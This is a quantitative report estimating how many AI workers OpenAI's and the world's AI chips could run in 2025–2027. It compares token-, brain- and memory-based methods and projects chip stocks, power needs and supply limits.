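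Thompson and colleagues also report evidence that software can improve faster than hardware. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while more efficient chips contributed a factor of 45. These figures concern training, so they don't show that models came to need 22,000 times less compute to run.

### Small beside humanity, large beside a profession

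An AI workforce could be tiny compared with humanity and still outnumber everyone in an important profession. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI laboratories together employ around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. The table compares Epoch AI's low, central and high estimates of OpenAI's potential AI workforce with four groups of people.

| Human group | Approximate size | 400,000 AI workers | 7 million AI workers | 300 million AI workers |
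|---|---|---|---|---|
| World labour force | 3.8 billion | 0.01% | 0.2% | 8% |
| Knowledge workers | 1 billion | 0.04% | 0.7% | 30% |
| Staff of the world's largest employer | 2.1 million | 0.2 times | 3 times | 140 times |
| Staff of frontier AI laboratories | 10,000 | 40 times | 700 times | 30,000 times |

On the central estimate, 1 per cent of OpenAI's inference chips could run 70,000 AI workers, seven times the combined staff of all the frontier laboratories. If these AI workers could do the same work as human researchers, they might set off the feedback loop that Karnofsky describes, which Epoch AI calls a more extreme scenario. But they would also need chips for experiments, so they would not necessarily make progress seven times as fast.

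Restrepo finds that when AI can do scientific research, growth becomes faster but does not explode. In the long run, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, output grows twice as fast as compute. But he assumes that compute grows at a constant rate, which rules out AI researchers speeding up its growth, so his result is weak evidence against the feedback loop.

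The number of AI workers is also a poor guide to how fast or skilled they are. Epoch AI acknowledges that it left running speed out of its estimate. A copy working at 100 times human speed would finish a year's work in less than four days. AI workers may share what they learn and eventually do tasks that no person can. A small population with rare skills could then have more influence than its size suggests.

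### Where the two sides agree and differ

Both sides accept that chips limit the number of AI workers and that the limit rises as companies build data centres and make models more efficient. Their estimates of the compute each worker needs differ by only about a factor of two. Karnofsky's 300 million copies, working around the clock, are equivalent to 900 million AI workers who each use about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day. Epoch AI's 7 million workers use about 10²⁵ FLOP a day in total, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ each. Karnofsky's workforce is about 130 times as large because he assumes hardware that can do about 270 times as much computation a day.

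This similarity may be a coincidence, because Karnofsky was describing a future human-level system and Epoch AI was describing GPT-5 on tasks it could already do. The brain estimates that Restrepo cites are between 10 and 10,000 times higher than Karnofsky's figure for running one copy. If each copy needed as much computing power as the highest estimate, the hardware that Karnofsky expected to run 300 million copies could run only 30,000.

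## How much computing one AI worker needs

Analysts have based their estimates of the compute one AI worker needs on the tokens a model writes, the computation a human brain seems to do, or the memory a running session uses. Their results range from less than one worker per H100e to more than 150. Most of this range comes from differences in how they measure human work. The same chips at the same speed can count as 350,000 workers or 80 million, depending on how many FLOP or tokens an analyst equates with a person's day of work.

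### Counting tokens

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of 7 million AI workers for OpenAI started from press reports about the company's compute. From these, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100e in total, with a 90 per cent interval from 800,000 to 1.4 million. About 44 per cent of this, or 480,000 H100e, went to inference. At full speed, those chips would do about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about utilisation, the useful total is about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, or 12 per cent of the peak.

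The number of tokens this computing can produce depends on the size of the model. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. A day's computing would then produce 17 to 100 trillion tokens.

Usage data suggest a figure in the lower part of that range. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier. At that growth rate, the total would have reached about 4 billion a day by September. If each message averages 4,000 tokens, and software calling the model through the API adds another 25%, GPT-5 would generate about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 19 trillion.

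That is about 40 million tokens a day for each H100e. Dean reached a similar rate from different inputs. He estimated that OpenAI used an average of 75,000 H100s to serve customers in 2024 and that they handled about 2 trillion tokens a day, or 27 million per chip. His count includes tokens the models read as well as those they wrote, so the two rates are less similar than they appear. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, more than 30 trillion a day, but that total probably also includes tokens the models read.

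Converting tokens into a number of workers is harder. If a person thinks the equivalent of 240,000 tokens a day, and a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a human one, 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the work of about 80 million people. Epoch AI's alternative estimate uses METR's tests, which record how long people need for software tasks that models also attempt. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

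The software tasks are the better evidence because they compare the finished work of AI and people. They cover only one kind of job, though, and the number of tokens needed to match a person's work varies a great deal between jobs. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would spend thinking about it. Epoch AI therefore combined the two methods to reach its median of 7 million workers, which is well inside the range from the software tasks and less than a tenth of the figure from thinking speed.

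Seven million workers divided by 480,000 H100e is about 15 workers per H100e. With three shifts a day, about five of those 15 are working at any moment. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval is 0.8 to 625 workers per H100e.

### Comparing with the brain

An older method estimates the computing an AI worker needs from how much a human brain does, rather than from tokens. Epoch AI used an estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, enough to match roughly 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

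Epoch AI describes this result of 116,000 brains as about 500 times smaller than its own, but its figure of 7 million is only 60 to 70 times as large. The gap is smaller still when both figures use the same units. The 116,000 brains would run around the clock, so they equal about 350,000 people working eight-hour shifts, or a twentieth of 7 million.

The figure for the brain is very uncertain. The estimates that Restrepo cites run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and Karnofsky assumed 10¹⁴ for a human-level AI. OpenAI's inference chips could have supported 3.5 million eight-hour workers at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per worker, but only 350 at 10¹⁸.

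The brain-based figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may be too high for work that language models can already do. At the speed of human thought, about eight tokens a second, GPT-5 would use 0.8 to 5 trillion FLOP/s, or 200 to 1,200 times less. The gap is smaller for finished work, because GPT-5 uses three to 33 times as many tokens on a day's software tasks as a person would think in a day. But even a model at the top of Epoch AI's size range, using 8 million tokens for eight hours' work, would average only about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

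No such check exists for work that language models cannot yet do. A system that could run a laboratory or manage a company might need far more computation than GPT-5, and the brain is one of the few reference points for estimating how much.

### Counting memory

Dean starts from memory, which is often the tighter limit when chips generate text. His specialised chip for 2027 has 17.8 terabytes of memory, and his leading model has 10 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the weights need 5 terabytes. He sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for the sessions.

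With sessions of 20,000 tokens, Dean fits 440 copies on each chip, so 1,000 chips hold 440,000. To generate one token for every copy, the chip reads the weights and all the working memory, which total 16 terabytes. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so it generates 45 tokens a second for each copy.

Dividing 11 terabytes among 440 sessions leaves 25 gigabytes for each, which is much less than the model he describes would ordinarily need. It has 250 layers, and each layer represents a token as a list of 50,000 numbers. In the standard design, the model stores two such lists, called the key and the value, for every token in every layer:

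**2 × 250 layers × 50,000 numbers × 20,000 tokens × ½ byte = 250 gigabytes**

Dean's figure therefore implies about tenfold compression, which he does not explain. This is plausible, since existing models save memory on this scale by having several parts of a layer share keys and values. Without the compression, each chip would hold 44 sessions. Each session would still produce 45 tokens a second, so the chip's total output would fall to a tenth.

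The length of a session matters just as much. At Dean's rate of 1.25 megabytes per token, a session of 262,000 tokens would fill about 330 gigabytes, and a chip would hold 33 of them. AI agents now work with histories of that length. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and keeps a record of each step.

Dean's calculation also leaves out the limit on how fast the chips can do arithmetic. A model with 10 trillion parameters needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP for each token, so the 440,000 copies, which together write about 20 million tokens a second, would need 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. His 1,000 chips are equivalent to 100,000 H100e, whose peak speed with 8-bit numbers is half that. Chips that calculate twice as fast with 4-bit numbers could just reach the required speed if their arithmetic units were never idle. At a more realistic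 30 per cent of that speed, they would write about 6 million tokens a second. If a person's day is worth 240,000 tokens, the slow arrangement would then supply about 2.2 million workers, compared with the 7 million that memory alone would allow.

### Trading copies for speed

In Dean's fast arrangement, ten chips share one set of weights and serve only ten sessions, so a hundred groups run 1,000 copies. Each group reads about 5.3 terabytes, nearly all of it weights, to write one token for each of its ten sessions. Its ten chips can together read 7,200 terabytes a second, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second.

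| | Slow arrangement | Fast arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens a second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens a second in total | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |
| Memory read for each token written | 36 gigabytes | 530 gigabytes |
| Time for one copy to write 240,000 tokens | 89 minutes | 3 minutes |

The limit on arithmetic affects only the slow arrangement, so allowing for it reduces the 15-fold difference in total output to about fourfold. This is close to the threefold cost of maximum speed in Erdil's simplified model.

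An operator loses much less output by choosing a speed in between. For early 2027, Dean forecasts 300,000 copies on 4,000 chips, with each copy writing 230 tokens a second, or 69 million in total. The same chips in the slow arrangement would write 79 million tokens a second, so in the arrangement Dean forecasts, each copy is five times faster and total output is only 13 per cent lower. This arrangement would still need almost all of the chips' 4-bit speed.

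Whether speed is worth paying for depends on the work. A thousand separate customer complaints can go to a thousand slow copies. But a long proof or a difficult repair to a program may have to be done one step at a time, and extra copies then do little to speed it up. vLLM (2026), a project that develops software for serving language models, likewise distinguishes cost per token, which determines how many agents can run on a fixed budget, from delay, which determines how quickly each agent gets through its cycle of reasoning and using tools.

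### Workers per H100e

Dividing each estimate by the number of H100e it uses makes the methods comparable. In the rows based on memory, a day's work is 240,000 tokens.

| Method | FLOP per worker-day | Eight-hour workers per H100e | At work at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, at the speed of thought | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 165 | 55 |
| Tokens, on software tasks | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁸ | 5 to 50 | 2 to 17 |
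| Tokens, both combined | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 15 | 5 |
| Brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Memory, slow copies | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 71 | 24 |
| Memory, slow copies at 30% of 4-bit speed | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 22 | 7 |
| Memory, fast copies | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 5 | 1.6 |

Epoch AI's figure of 15 workers is close to the 22 from Dean's adjusted slow arrangement, but the two rest on very different assumptions. Dean's model is between 33 and 200 times as large as GPT-5 in Epoch AI's estimate, so each token takes that much more calculation. He offsets this by assuming that chips waste much less of their capacity and that a day's work takes fewer tokens. If each of his copies used 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day, as GPT-5 does on software tasks, the adjusted slow arrangement would supply only 0.6 to 6 workers per H100e.

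The range of 5 to 50 has the strongest support for work that 2025 models could do, because it is based on tasks that a model completed and people timed. The true uncertainty is wider, because the range assumes 19 trillion tokens a day and applies results from software work to every other kind of work.

### Agents on real chips

By 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, had a benchmark that directly measured how many agents a chip can serve. The benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing code and adds more agents until the system takes too long to produce each agent's first token or generates the rest too slowly.

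NVIDIA reports that its GB300 chip served 57.5 agents at once running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an openly available model, while its older H200 served 1.4. A GB300 has roughly the same 8-bit speed as a GB200, or 2.5 H100e, and an H200 has the same speed as an H100, so the newer chip served about 23 agents per H100e and the older one 1.4. NVIDIA has an interest in showing the newer chip at its best, but the test belongs to an outside company.

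A sixteenfold difference between chips with the same nominal computing power makes the H100e a poor unit for counting agents. One explanation, from *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for agents, is that a chip can run out of memory for sessions while its arithmetic units and memory bandwidth are both still underused. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a large model's weights may leave little of it for long sessions.

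Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, responds to this problem with an index that covers memory and the links between chips as well as calculating speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the workload the index is based on, in which each request comes with 262,000 tokens of history already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this index a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, compared with 41 times in NVIDIA's results. The index is theoretical, and when Epoch AI, where Li works, tested it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted output.

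Keeping an agent's history in memory makes a large difference to these counts. Epoch AI's limit of fewer than two coding sessions per GB200 chip came mostly from the computing needed to read long prompts. An agent with its history in memory reads only what is new at each step, which probably explains much of the gap between that limit and the count of 57.5.

Frontier models need much more hardware than DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips that memory makers can supply from 2025 through 2027. The estimate is about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, between 33 and 171 million with frontier models. A frontier agent would therefore use 11 to 58 times as much hardware.

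If Li and Bye assumed NVIDIA's measured figure of about 57.5 DeepSeek agents per GB300, their figures imply one to five frontier agents per GB300, or 0.4 to 2 per H100e. GPT-5 seems to have needed less computing per session in 2025. At 45 tokens a second, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would come from almost 5 million sessions running nonstop, or about ten per H100e. The 2025 figure mostly describes short chatbot conversations, so part of the increase in computing reflects a change in what people ask models to do.

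One agent is not equivalent to one worker. Li and Bye compare them by hours worked, and an agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, as long as 4.2 full-time employees. Assuming an eight-hour workday and an agent that does exactly one person's work while it runs, frontier models would supply between one and six workers per H100e, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300 chips would supply about 69. Agents write faster than people, which would raise these numbers, but they also take more steps. 01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) reports that agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people on computer tasks.

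### Whether the need is falling or rising

The cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to a September 2026 study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that *Economic impact of AI* summarises. As with the earlier price comparisons, some of the fall may come from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. If all of it came from using less compute, an H100e that supports 15 workers would support almost 200 on the same tasks a year later.

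Newer chips also serve more agents for the same calculating speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with those sold up to a year earlier. Their total capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold while their 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold, so each H100e could serve about 1.8 times as many agents on average. According to the Russian report, the next gain is likely to be smaller. On Li's index, NVIDIA's coming VR200 should have about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, whereas the GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200.

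Meanwhile, each job now uses many more tokens. NVIDIA cites a study of 100 trillion tokens of use by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The average prompt had grown about fourfold, and a single request from an agent used 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat.

Agents now account for most of the traffic on OpenRouter. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that in August 2026 agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion, on a seven-day average. Agents first overtook people in February, and since then agents' use had grown 14-fold and people's 2.8-fold. OpenAI's business customers have also shifted towards agents. In June, according to vLLM, OpenAI reported that its coding agent Codex wrote 64 per cent of the tokens these customers received from Codex and ChatGPT together. Token use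 can grow because jobs get longer or because there are more of them, so these figures do not by themselves show that a worker needs more compute.

They also overstate the computing involved. More than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens on OpenRouter were cached prompts, text the model had already processed and kept in memory. The rest came to at most 1.1 trillion tokens, less than the total for people. Tom's Hardware also describes a call-centre consultancy where 96 per cent of the input to its own agents was old conversation they were rereading.

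Cached text needs little new calculation, but it must be stored. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, describes coding sessions with more than a million tokens of history. At the rate for Llama 3 70B, a million tokens would fill about 330 gigabytes, more than the memory of four H100s. Operators can move some of this data to ordinary memory or solid-state drives, which are cheaper but slower, and bring it back when the agent takes its next step. Caching therefore replaces some of an AI worker's calculation with memory use, which a count of H100e does not measure.

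Prices suggest that an hour of the best AI has become more expensive. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the compute in their projection would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if it served paying customers at current prices. Divided among a fifth of their 33 to 171 million frontier agents, that is $9 to $92 for each hour an agent runs. In 2025, GPT-5 writing 45 tokens a second at $10 per million would have cost about $1.60 an hour, plus a charge for input tokens. A newer agent may accomplish much more in an hour, so the cost of a finished job could still have fallen.

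The amount of computing one AI worker needs depends on which model it uses. The compute needed for a job that an older model could already do is falling, probably several-fold a year. For a worker that always uses the best model available, evidence from 2026 suggests that the need is flat or rising, because developers and customers have used the efficiency gains to run larger models and longer sessions.

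Much smaller models might not bring a proportional increase in workers. Dean expects the leading model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, as AI systems take over the research that makes models more efficient. At 240,000 tokens a day each, his forecasts imply about 62 workers per H100e at the start of the year and 93 at the end, an increase of only 50% from a fivefold reduction in size. Even with smaller weights, a chip must still read each session's working memory, which already accounts for 11 of the 16 terabytes read at each step in his slow arrangement.

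## How many workers existing and planned data centres could host

Multiplying the number of workers per H100e by the number of H100e in the world gives the maximum number of AI workers worldwide. The number of H100e is also an estimate, because nobody publishes a count of the world's AI chips and most chipmakers keep their unit sales secret.

### Counting chips from sales figures

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates how many AI chips the largest makers have delivered. For Nvidia, which supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue and keeps only the part from computing products, which excludes networking equipment such as cables and switches. It splits this revenue among chip models using Nvidia executives' statements to investors, then divides each model's revenue by an average price drawn from news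 reports and analysts' estimates.

For the third quarter of 2025, this method gives about $23 billion in sales of the B300, Nvidia's newest chip at the time. At $43,000 each, that is 541,000 chips. Each counts as about 2.5 H100e, so they add 1.37 million H100e to the world's stock.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. If Huang's numbers are right, Epoch AI's total is too low by almost 900,000 H100e, or about 5 per cent of what the whole industry had sold by then.

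Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid Broadcom about $12 billion for them in 2025. To estimate how many chips that bought, it divides the total by a price per chip, which it calculates from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For example, Broadcom spends about $5,000 to make a TPU v7 and sells it to Google for about $12,000.

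The evidence for Amazon and Huawei is weaker. In January 2026, Epoch AI used the size of Amazon's data centres to estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon disclosed a few weeks later that it had 1.4 million. The extra 1.1 million chips amount to only about 700,000 H100e, less than 4 per cent of the world total. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, whose figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

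The database leaves out smaller chipmakers and most chips from before 2022. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters little because chips sold before 2024 make up only about 8 per cent of the stock. Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central figure.

### The stock and its growth

By this method, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number in operation depends on how long chips take to start running after they are sold. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, took about three months to install them in early 2025 and a matter of weeks by the end of the year. The full lag could be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware. If the lag is one quarter, 16 million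 H100e were running at the end of 2025, the number sold by the end of September. If it is two quarters, 12 million were running.

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, the world's capacity had grown to 20.2 million H100e by 31 March 2026, which fits a lag of one quarter between a chip's sale and its use. Chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, so the 2.6-fold growth Li found brought the total to about 31 million by mid-2026. With that lag, those chips would have been running by the end of September 2026.

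Nvidia's latest results give a rough idea of sales after that. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October, up 110 per cent on a year earlier. In recent years, computing products have brought in 80 to 85 per cent of data-centre revenue. At that share, and at the B300's price of about $17,000 per H100e, Nvidia would have sold a little over 5 million H100e in the quarter. The true figure may be higher, because nearly $20 billion of the revenue came from Rubin, a new generation of chips that probably offers more computing per dollar. If Nvidia still supplies about 60 per cent of the market, the industry had sold around 40 million H100e by the end of October.

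Growth in AI computing capacity has slowed since the surge that followed ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates growth of 3.3 times a year from the trend in quarterly sales since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.7 to 4.1. That average includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin chips arrived in large numbers.

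Capacity for running agents has grown faster, mainly because of Blackwell chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, these chips supplied about 73 per cent of this capacity by mid-2026 but only half of the world's 8-bit computing speed. Blackwell's advantage is already adding less to growth. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 had 3.3 times the agent capacity of those sold a year earlier, while the capacity of the whole stock grew 4.6-fold over the year.

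A few companies own most of these chips, though they rent much of the capacity to others. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. More than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing is in the United States, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

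### From chips to workers

The table multiplies the world's stock of chips by the low, central and high ratios from Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, which are 0.83, 14.6 and 625 workers per H100e. The first two rows use the stock running at the end of 2025, and the last two use the stock running by about September 2026. Both stock figures include an installation lag of one quarter.

| Chips and their use | Low | Central | High |
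|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million H100e, all on inference | 13 million workers | 230 million | 10 billion |
| 16 million H100e, half on inference | 7 million | 120 million | 5 billion |
| 31 million H100e, all on inference | 26 million | 450 million | 19 billion |
| 31 million H100e, half on inference | 13 million | 230 million | 10 billion |

The estimates vary mainly because of the compute assumed per worker, which makes the low and high columns differ by a factor of 750. The number of chips matters less, since using half the chips for inference instead of all of them halves the result, and the uncertainty about installation changes it by a third.

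The table is only an illustration. It assumes that every chip in the world runs a model like GPT-5 as efficiently as OpenAI's chips did in 2025, on tasks that GPT-5 could already do. No owner would devote every chip to this, and many chips have less memory or older software than OpenAI's.

The best-supported range is narrower, at 5 to 50 workers per H100e on software tasks. At that rate, 16 million H100e could host 80 to 800 million workers, equivalent to 2–21 per cent of the human labour force. Li and Bye's figures imply one to six workers per H100e for the frontier agents of 2026, so the 31 million H100e of September 2026 could host about 30 to 190 million. Although the stock of chips nearly doubled in nine months, it might host fewer workers running the best models of 2026 than the smaller stock could have hosted running GPT-5.

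A separate calculation from Epoch AI is based on how fast chips can generate tokens. It models all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's computing power, and corrects the results using 111 tests on real hardware. Running Kimi K2.6, these chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with prompts of 25,000 tokens, and 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

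If a day's software work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, 6 billion tokens a second would support 65 to 650 million workers. This is close to the range from software tasks, although it covers less than half of the world's computing. At 500 million tokens a second, the same chips would support only 5 to 54 million workers. Prompt length therefore changes the worldwide ceiling more than a year of chip production does.

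### Converting gigawatts into chips

Companies usually describe planned data centres by their electrical power, so estimating how many workers they could host means converting gigawatts (GW) to H100e. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it rents had a total capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023. Their capacity tripled to 0.6 GW over the next year and reached 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100e.

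The conversion can also start from individual chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice the maximum rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. A B300 is rated at 1,400 watts, so it needs about 2,800 watts of data centre capacity. The table's single-chip rows use this rule, and the last row uses Dean's forecast of 550 watts per H100e in 2027.

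| Basis | H100e per GW |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 500,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 670,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 890,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 710,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 900,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1.05 million |
| Google TPU v7 | 1.2 million |
| Dean's forecast for 2027 | 1.8 million |

Epoch AI derived the OpenAI figures from chip specifications and a guess about which chips OpenAI was using, so they are not independent measurements. However, OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 implies a broadly similar number of chips, so about 0.9 million H100e per GW is a reasonable figure for a data centre full of 2025 hardware. OpenAI's ratio improved by about a third each year as newer chips arrived. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about 1.6 million H100e per GW at the end of 2027.

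### Planned capacity

OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" GW. If that means 12 GW, the figure Epoch AI uses as an example, OpenAI would have 11 million H100e at the 2025 ratio of H100e to GW and 19 million at the projected ratio. The higher figure is more than the whole world had running at the end of 2025. If OpenAI still gave 44 per cent of its chips to inference and each worker needed as much compute as in Epoch AI's estimate, it could run 70 to 120 million AI workers, compared with 7 million in 2025.

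Other companies have plans on a similar scale. ITPro's *‘Now, compute is revenue’* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division, which less than six months earlier announced plans to deploy one million Nvidia chips, now intends to buy another two million. If each chip is at least as fast as a GB200, the three million will add at least 7.5 million H100e.

The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest that month was a Google site with 80,000 H100e. By June 2025 it was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, with 300,000. New Carlisle had around 500,000 H100e by the end of 2025, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's whole inference fleet. The AI company xAI aims to expand its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to about 1.4 million H100e, enough for about 20 million workers at 14.6 per H100e.

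The large data centres that Epoch AI tracks had 5.2 million H100e in March 2026, only 26 per cent of the world total.

Recent sales growth is a better basis for projecting the total stock than a list of announced projects, which companies may cancel or delay. From 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026, the total would reach 88 million by the end of 2027 if it doubled every year, or 130 million if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year. If installation takes one or two quarters, between about 60 and 100 million H100e would be running at the end of 2027.

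At 14.6 workers per H100e, these chips could host 0.9 to 1.5 billion workers if all of them ran only inference, or about half as many if half of them did. At the ratios for the frontier agents of 2026, the maximum would be 60 to 600 million. Both sets of ratios will probably change before the end of 2027, so these figures show only the effect of the extra chips.

### The AI 2027 forecast and the actual stock

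In April 2025, Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100e for the end of that year, 40 million for 2026 and 100 million for 2027. The 2026 and 2027 figures in the table's last two columns are projections from the same growth rates, with a one-quarter lag for chips in operation.

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Chips sold | Chips running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million H100e (estimate) | 7 million | 5 million |
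| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 16 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 44 to 50 million | 37 to 39 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 88 to 130 million | 74 to 102 million |

The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Dean counts chips produced, so sales are the closer comparison. Chipmakers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025, somewhat more than the 11 million he expected, which offset his overestimate of the stock at the end of 2024. His forecast for 2027 is within the range for sales but near the top of the range for chips in operation.

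Dean and Epoch AI use slightly different units. Dean measures chips by total processing performance, which multiplies the number of operations per second by the number of bits in each. For most chips this gives the same answer as Epoch AI's 8-bit measure, because a chip usually runs twice as fast when the numbers it works with are half as long. The GB300 is an exception, since it does about three times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones. It counts as 2.5 H100e by its 8-bit speed but would count as 3.8 by its 4-bit performance. Dean also leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, such as the H20 that Nvidia made for China, which Epoch AI includes at 0.15 H100e each. Neither difference changes the comparison much.

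Spending has exceeded Dean's forecast by a wider margin than the supply of chips has. Dean expected the world to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI expected the annual rate to approach $1 trillion during 2026. Some of this money pays for buildings and power equipment that later chips will use. The wider margin may also mean that the price of computing has fallen more slowly than Dean expected.

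### Memory, packaging and wafers

The most immediate limit on growth is the supply of parts, above all memory. In August 2026, Nvidia said its customers' forecasts implied that demand would double the following year, but its suppliers could support growth of only about 70 per cent. The company had raised its long-term purchase commitments from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, mostly to secure memory (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*, 2026).

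The forecast of 70 per cent is for growth in Nvidia's revenue in its 2028 financial year, which starts around February 2027. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia could sell about 2.2 times as much computing power as in the year before. A shortage of this kind slows growth in computing power from 2.5 times a year to a little over two.

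Dean had expected memory and advanced packaging to be the tightest limits until the end of 2027. Packaging is the step that joins a processor to its memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of it for AI chips. Dean assumed that suppliers would double their capacity each year, but that more difficult designs would use up part of the gain, so the chip area produced would grow about 1.65 times a year. Better designs would also increase the computing power per unit of area by a factor of 1.35 a year, so the total computing power produced would grow about 2.2 times a year.

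A harder limit may come later from wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. AI chips used at most 3 per cent of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, so chipmakers could make more of them by taking capacity from phones and other products. Dean expected AI's share to reach up to 40 per cent by 2027. He thought growth in chip production would then slow to about 1.25 times a year, because new factories take a long time to build. At the rate of design improvement he assumed, the computing power produced each year would then grow about 1.7 times a year.

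### Power and finance

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s (H100e). These chips alone would draw over 10 GW, about twice New York City's average consumption, and the data centres running them would need roughly twice as much power as the chips. At 1.6 million H100e per GW, the 60 to 100 million H100e projected for the end of 2027 would need about 38 to 63 GW. If efficiency stayed at its 2025 level, they would need 67 to 111 GW.

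Dean's forecast of 62 GW is at the top of the lower range. He expected about 50 GW of it to be in the United States, or around 3.5 per cent of the country's generating capacity. That share is small, but developers need the power at particular sites and within a year or two. They may also face more political resistance. Understanding AI notes that many candidates campaigned against data centres in the US elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress.

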